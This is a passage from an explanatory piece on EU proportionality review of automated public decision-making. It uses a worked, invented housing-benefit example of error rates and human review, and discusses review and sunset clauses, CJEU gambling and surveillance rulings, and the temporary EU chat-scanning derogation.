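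### Giving each prediction a threshold

Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 housing benefit applications a year and wants software to make these decisions, with employees reviewing each one. Before launch, the agency could write a testable claim for each step of the proportionality test.

| Step | Prediction | Check | Threshold | If the system misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | The software will only decide housing benefit claims | List every use of its results | No other use | End the extra use |
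| Suitability | The software gets 2% of decisions wrong | Independent staff redo a random sample | At most 2% | Retrain it |
| Necessity | No less intrusive option works as well | Try the best alternative on some of the claims | The alternative does clearly worse | Switch to the alternative |
| Balance | 400 wrong decisions remain after review | Re-examine final decisions, by group and severity | Fewer than the 1,000 that staff left when they decided alone | Improve review, narrow the use or withdraw the system |

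The agency should set the consequences in advance because withdrawing the software becomes harder once staff have been moved to other work. The claim that the software is necessary can fail even if it performs as predicted, for example because a new program needs less personal data.

The agency also has to decide how to measure errors. If software flags 600 of a million passengers and 500 of those flags are wrong, five out of six flags are wrong, but only 0.05% of passengers are wrongly flagged. An officer needs the first figure to know how far to trust a flag, while the second measures the share of all passengers affected by the errors. As with a threshold, the agency should choose its measure before it sees the results.

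### One hundred thousand decisions a year

If reviewers never change a correct decision, the number of errors left is:

decisions × system's error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

These invented figures compare the agency's predictions with its first reassessment:

| | Prior test | First reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 2,000 (2%) | 3,000 (3%) |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 1,600 (80%) | 900 (30%) |
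| Errors left | 400 | 2,100 |
| Compared with the manual process | 600 fewer | 1,100 more |

The agency justified the system partly on the grounds that it would reduce wrong decisions. There are now more than twice as many as before, so that part of the justification has failed.

Most of the damage comes from reviewers missing errors. If they had caught 80% of the errors, 600 would have remained even with the less accurate software. If the software had met its 2% target but reviewers had caught only 30%, 1,400 would have remained. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that impact assessments should both set requirements for the people who intervene and review how those people perform. In this example, an assessment that examined only the software would have missed the main reason for the failure.

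The prior test also left out the errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers wrongly changed 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, they would add 980 errors to the predicted 400. The total of 1,380 would have exceeded the manual process's 1,000, so the system would have failed the test before launch if these errors had been counted.

In practice, the agency has to estimate all these figures from samples. If it found four errors in 200 final decisions, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so the agency could not tell whether the system is worse than the old process. Finding 21 errors in 1,000 decisions would narrow the range to about 1.3% to 3.2%, which is entirely above the manual rate of 1%.

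### Retrain, review better, narrow or withdraw?

Suppose reviewers currently spend 30 seconds on each decision, a careful review takes five minutes, and an employee needs 15 minutes to decide a claim without software. Suppose also that the software makes 2,400 of its 3,000 errors in 20,000 complicated claims, such as those from people with irregular incomes, and that staff deciding those claims themselves would make 500 errors.

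| Response | Errors left | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,100 | 833 |
| Retrain the software to its original 2% | 1,400 | 833 |
| Review carefully and catch 80% | 600 | 8,333 |
| Retrain and review carefully | 400 | 8,333 |
| Let staff decide the complicated claims | 920 | 5,667 |
| Withdraw the software | 1,000 | 25,000 |

Retraining the software would not be enough here, even if it fully restored the accuracy the agency had promised. It is the obvious response to a less accurate system and leaves staff hours unchanged, but the current reviews could bring the total under 1,000 only if the agency reduced the software's error rate below about 1.4%.

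Careful review leaves 320 fewer errors than narrower use and takes 2,667 more hours. At €40 an hour, that is about €333 for each error avoided, which seems reasonable when a wrongful refusal could lead to a family losing its home. But the 80% figure is still a prediction, so the agency should test the new procedure on a few hundred claims before relying on it.

Withdrawing the system leaves more errors than careful review or narrower use and needs by far the most staff, so it is not automatically the right response to a failed test. Under the Platform Work Directive, too, ending a system's use is one possible remedy. But if the agency cannot show that another remedy works, withdrawal is the only option whose results it already knows.

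The agency also has to decide what to do until it finds a permanent solution. The system produces about 92 more wrong decisions a month than the manual process did, so six months of retraining would add about 550. Sending the complicated claims to staff immediately would prevent most of that harm.

### If the software becomes much more accurate

Now suppose a new model reduces the software's error rate to 0.2%. Even without review, the software would make 200 errors a year, far fewer than remain after the manual process.

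Careful review of every decision would still catch 160 of these errors at a cost of about €333,000, or €2,080 per error. When the software made 3,000 errors, the same review would have caught 2,400 of them for about €140 each. If reviewers wrongly changed 0.2% of the correct decisions, they would now add more errors than they removed.

These figures may justify replacing compulsory review with lighter duties, such as review on request and a yearly check of 1,000 random decisions. Two errors in such a sample would suggest a true error rate below about 0.7%. At 15 minutes per decision, the check would take 250 hours and cost €10,000. The agency should keep the yearly check, because a change in the benefit rules could make the software unreliable again without anyone noticing.

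But the total does not show who is affected by the errors. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants live in shared housing for disabled people, and staff used to make mistakes in 1% of their cases, or 20 a year. If half of the new model's 200 errors fall on this group, it now has 100 a year, or 5% of its cases. That is five times as many as before, even though the total has fallen by 80%.

The total also counts a late payment and a lost home equally. If 900 of the 1,000 manual errors delayed a payment by a week and 100 wrongly refused a claim, while all 200 of the software's errors are wrongful refusals, the number of wrongful refusals, the more serious error, has doubled. To tell whether the lighter duties are justified, the agency therefore needs separate thresholds for serious errors and for groups that the system could disadvantage.

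### Reassessing the rule as well

If a law had required careful review of every decision, the new model would have made each correction about 15 times as expensive. A rule that was proportionate when adopted can therefore become excessive because the systems it regulates improve. The Proportionality Test Directive requires states to monitor their rules on professions for this reason, and case law takes a similar approach to at least some other restrictions.

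In the CJEU's *Admiral Casinos & Entertainment* (2016), a licensed Austrian company sued cafés and petrol stations that housed unlicensed gaming machines belonging to Czech and Slovak companies. The defendants argued that Austria's gambling law violated the freedom to provide services. The Austrian court hearing the case thought later developments should not reopen the question once the highest courts had found the law valid when adopted. It reasoned that population growth, immigration and the economy could all influence a law's effects and were hard to evaluate.

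The CJEU disagreed, holding that a review of proportionality must be "dynamic rather than static" and take account of a law's effects after adoption, although national courts do not have to establish those effects "empirically and definitely". The ruling concerns gambling, but the court was interpreting the Treaty freedom that also protects other services. A firm could use the same argument against an outdated duty to review automated decisions, and the state would then have to defend the duty with evidence. In *Case C-3/17*, another gambling case, the CJEU held that a national court must draw the consequences if a state fails to prove that its restriction is justified and proportionate.

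The Austrian court's worry about causes is still serious. The housing benefit software may have improved because developers trained it on the reviewers' corrections, in which case abolishing review could make it worse again. A state could test this by lifting the review duty for a random tenth of claims for a year. If the error rate stayed at 0.2%, the agency would find about 20 errors among these 10,000 decisions, and if it rose to 1%, about 100. Review would still protect the other nine tenths of applicants.

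Such trials are a form of experimental legislation, in which legislators test a rule for a limited time or on a limited group. Ruschemeier (2024) discusses experimental clauses, temporary laws and evaluations as ways to regulate fast-changing technology without abandoning legislation.

### Review clauses and sunset clauses

A review clause requires somebody to evaluate a law by a certain date, but the law continues if nobody changes it. A sunset clause ends the law on a certain date unless legislators renew it.

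Schrepel's *Adaptive Regulation* (2026) compared eight EU digital laws and found that nearly all require evaluations, typically every three to five years. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must assess the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses every year, and broader parts of the law every four years. Schrepel argues that a review should be able to relax rules as well as tighten them, so that they stay proportionate to the actual risk. But The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) criticises the lack of any system for continuously monitoring the AI Act's own effects. Providers, by contrast, must monitor their products throughout each product's life.

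A review can also become a formality. In April 2026 the Commission declared the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, "fit for purpose". Truth on the Market's *Fit for Purpose, Unfit for Review* (2026), a commentary opposed to that conclusion, doubts that the review could ever have found failure. Its criticism still suggests a useful test for any review. If the reviewers cannot say what result would have led them to recommend repeal, they have not really tested the law.

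Sunset clauses put more pressure on legislators but reduce legal certainty somewhat. A company may hesitate to build a review department for a duty that could expire in three years. Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in line with society, and so provide more certainty in the long run. According to WFD's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, which concerns emergency laws, such clauses provide effective safeguards only if legislators draft them well and combine them with a substantive review. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted that empirical studies were scarce.

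The choice between a review clause and a sunset clause should depend on who suffers if legislators do nothing. A review clause is safer for a duty to review benefit decisions, because if the duty expires during a political deadlock, applicants lose their protection even if the software is still unreliable. A sunset clause suits exceptional permission to use an intrusive system, because the people subject to the system regain their protection unless legislators justify the permission again.

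### A temporary law on scanning messages

The EU has used a sunset clause in this way. A 2021 regulation exempted messaging and webmail providers from some confidentiality rules so they could voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. It was due to expire in August 2024, but legislators extended it to April 2026. It then lapsed, and Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse material* reports that it will apply until April 2028.

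The lapse gave legislators a chance to narrow the permission. In July 2026 members of the European Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, and the version that governments adopted still exempts them, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). But expiry dates had not led legislators to correct every fault. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Opinion 7/2026* (2026) repeated two criticisms from 2020, that the law gave companies no clear legal basis for processing the data and that it lacked effective safeguards against indiscriminate scanning.

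The evaluation before the latest extension also shows what happens without common measurements. The European Commission reported in November 2025 that providers had calculated their error rates in different ways:

| Provider | What it counted as an error | Error rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm | 0.54% |
| Meta | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items it acted on | 0.12% |
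| Yubo, a social app | Suspected grooming cases in which moderators took no action | 13% |
| Microsoft | Not enough data to calculate a rate | None |

Meta's low error rate does not mean that its software was more accurate than Google's. Users appealed against action on about 76,900 of 1.5 million items, and about 2.3% of these appeals succeeded. Meta counted only these successful appeals, about 1,800, as errors. If the same share of all the items was wrong, there would be about 35,000 errors. The true number could be much lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but Meta's method cannot determine it.

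The European Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to settle whether the exemption was proportionate, but that there were "no indications" that it was disproportionate. Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against the scanning, objects in *Chat control evaluation report* to governments' attempt to make the law permanent on this basis. He has a good point about the burden of proof, because weak data should not count in favour of a measure that intrudes on private communications, especially when the companies using it supply the data.

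In support of the exemption, the Commission reported that authorities had identified thousands of children during the period. It considered a minimum number of rescued children an inappropriate standard because abuse so gravely harms each child. But legislators can reject such a minimum and still require every company to calculate false alarms in the same way and make corrections when they exceed a set limit.

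### Approval that nobody revisits

A deployer may treat a successful prior test as permanent permission. After a year of automation, the benefits agency may have lost the employees who could decide claims without software. Its figure of 1,000 errors may also be out of date because the claims have changed.

The agency could address both problems by having staff decide a random 5% of claims each year without software. At 15 minutes each, these 5,000 claims would take 1,250 hours. The agency would keep some people who know the work and have a current error rate for comparison.

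Approvals could also expire unless the deployer submits new evidence. Someone other than the deployer should then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. In a 2020 ruling on automated analysis of communications data for national security, the CJEU required review by a court or an independent body whose decision is binding. Most automated decisions do not need a court's permission, but the result of the assessment should still be binding, so that the deployer cannot ignore a failure.

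### Launching first and testing later

The agency might also use the promise of a later assessment to excuse a weak first one, arguing that nobody can know how software will perform until it handles real claims. This is partly true. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies because regulators know little about them at first.

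But the agency could have discovered its mistake before a full launch by running a trial on 2,000 old claims. The software would have made about 60 errors, and reviewers would have caught about 18 of them. Carefully reviewing all 2,000 claims would have taken 167 hours. Instead, the launch caused 1,100 more wrong decisions in one year than the manual process would have.

A later assessment cannot give someone back a home they have lost, so a deployer should start on a small scale when it is unsure whether a system will cause serious harm. A regulator should also ask to see the original predictions. Providers that scan messages did not tell the European Commission whether they had carried out a prior data protection impact assessment, so there is nothing to compare the later figures with. Levitina warns of "compliance washing", in which organisations put formal compliance ahead of protecting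 people. Annual assessments do not prevent this if each one sets a new target close to the latest result.

### Limits that accuracy cannot remove

Some objections to automation do not depend on how often it is wrong. In the passenger case, the CJEU ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review, partly because people could not find out why such software had flagged them and so could not defend themselves in court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the judges also cut the time states may keep ordinary passengers' data from five years to six months. A lower error rate would not remove either limit. The Dutch court that rejected SyRI likewise relied on missing safeguards, without calculating how many people the system had wrongly flagged.

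Message scanning raises a similar problem. The EDPS argued that analysing everyone's text messages for possible new offences was excessive even if the software looked only for relevant indicators. Even software that never flagged anyone wrongly would analyse the messages of millions of people whom nobody suspects.

The benefits agency therefore has to check such limits before it counts errors. If its software unlawfully used applicants' ethnic origin, reducing the error rate from 3% to 0.2% would not make that use lawful. The reduction also would not help an applicant if nobody could explain why their application was refused.

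Accuracy still matters where the law permits proportionate intrusions, since a system that is usually wrong is hard to justify. Rights-based limits may also need reassessment, but with different evidence. If developers found a reliable way to explain a self-learning system's results, one reason for the CJEU's restriction would become weaker. Assessors would have to establish this by testing whether people could understand and challenge the explanations, because a low error rate is not evidence that they could.
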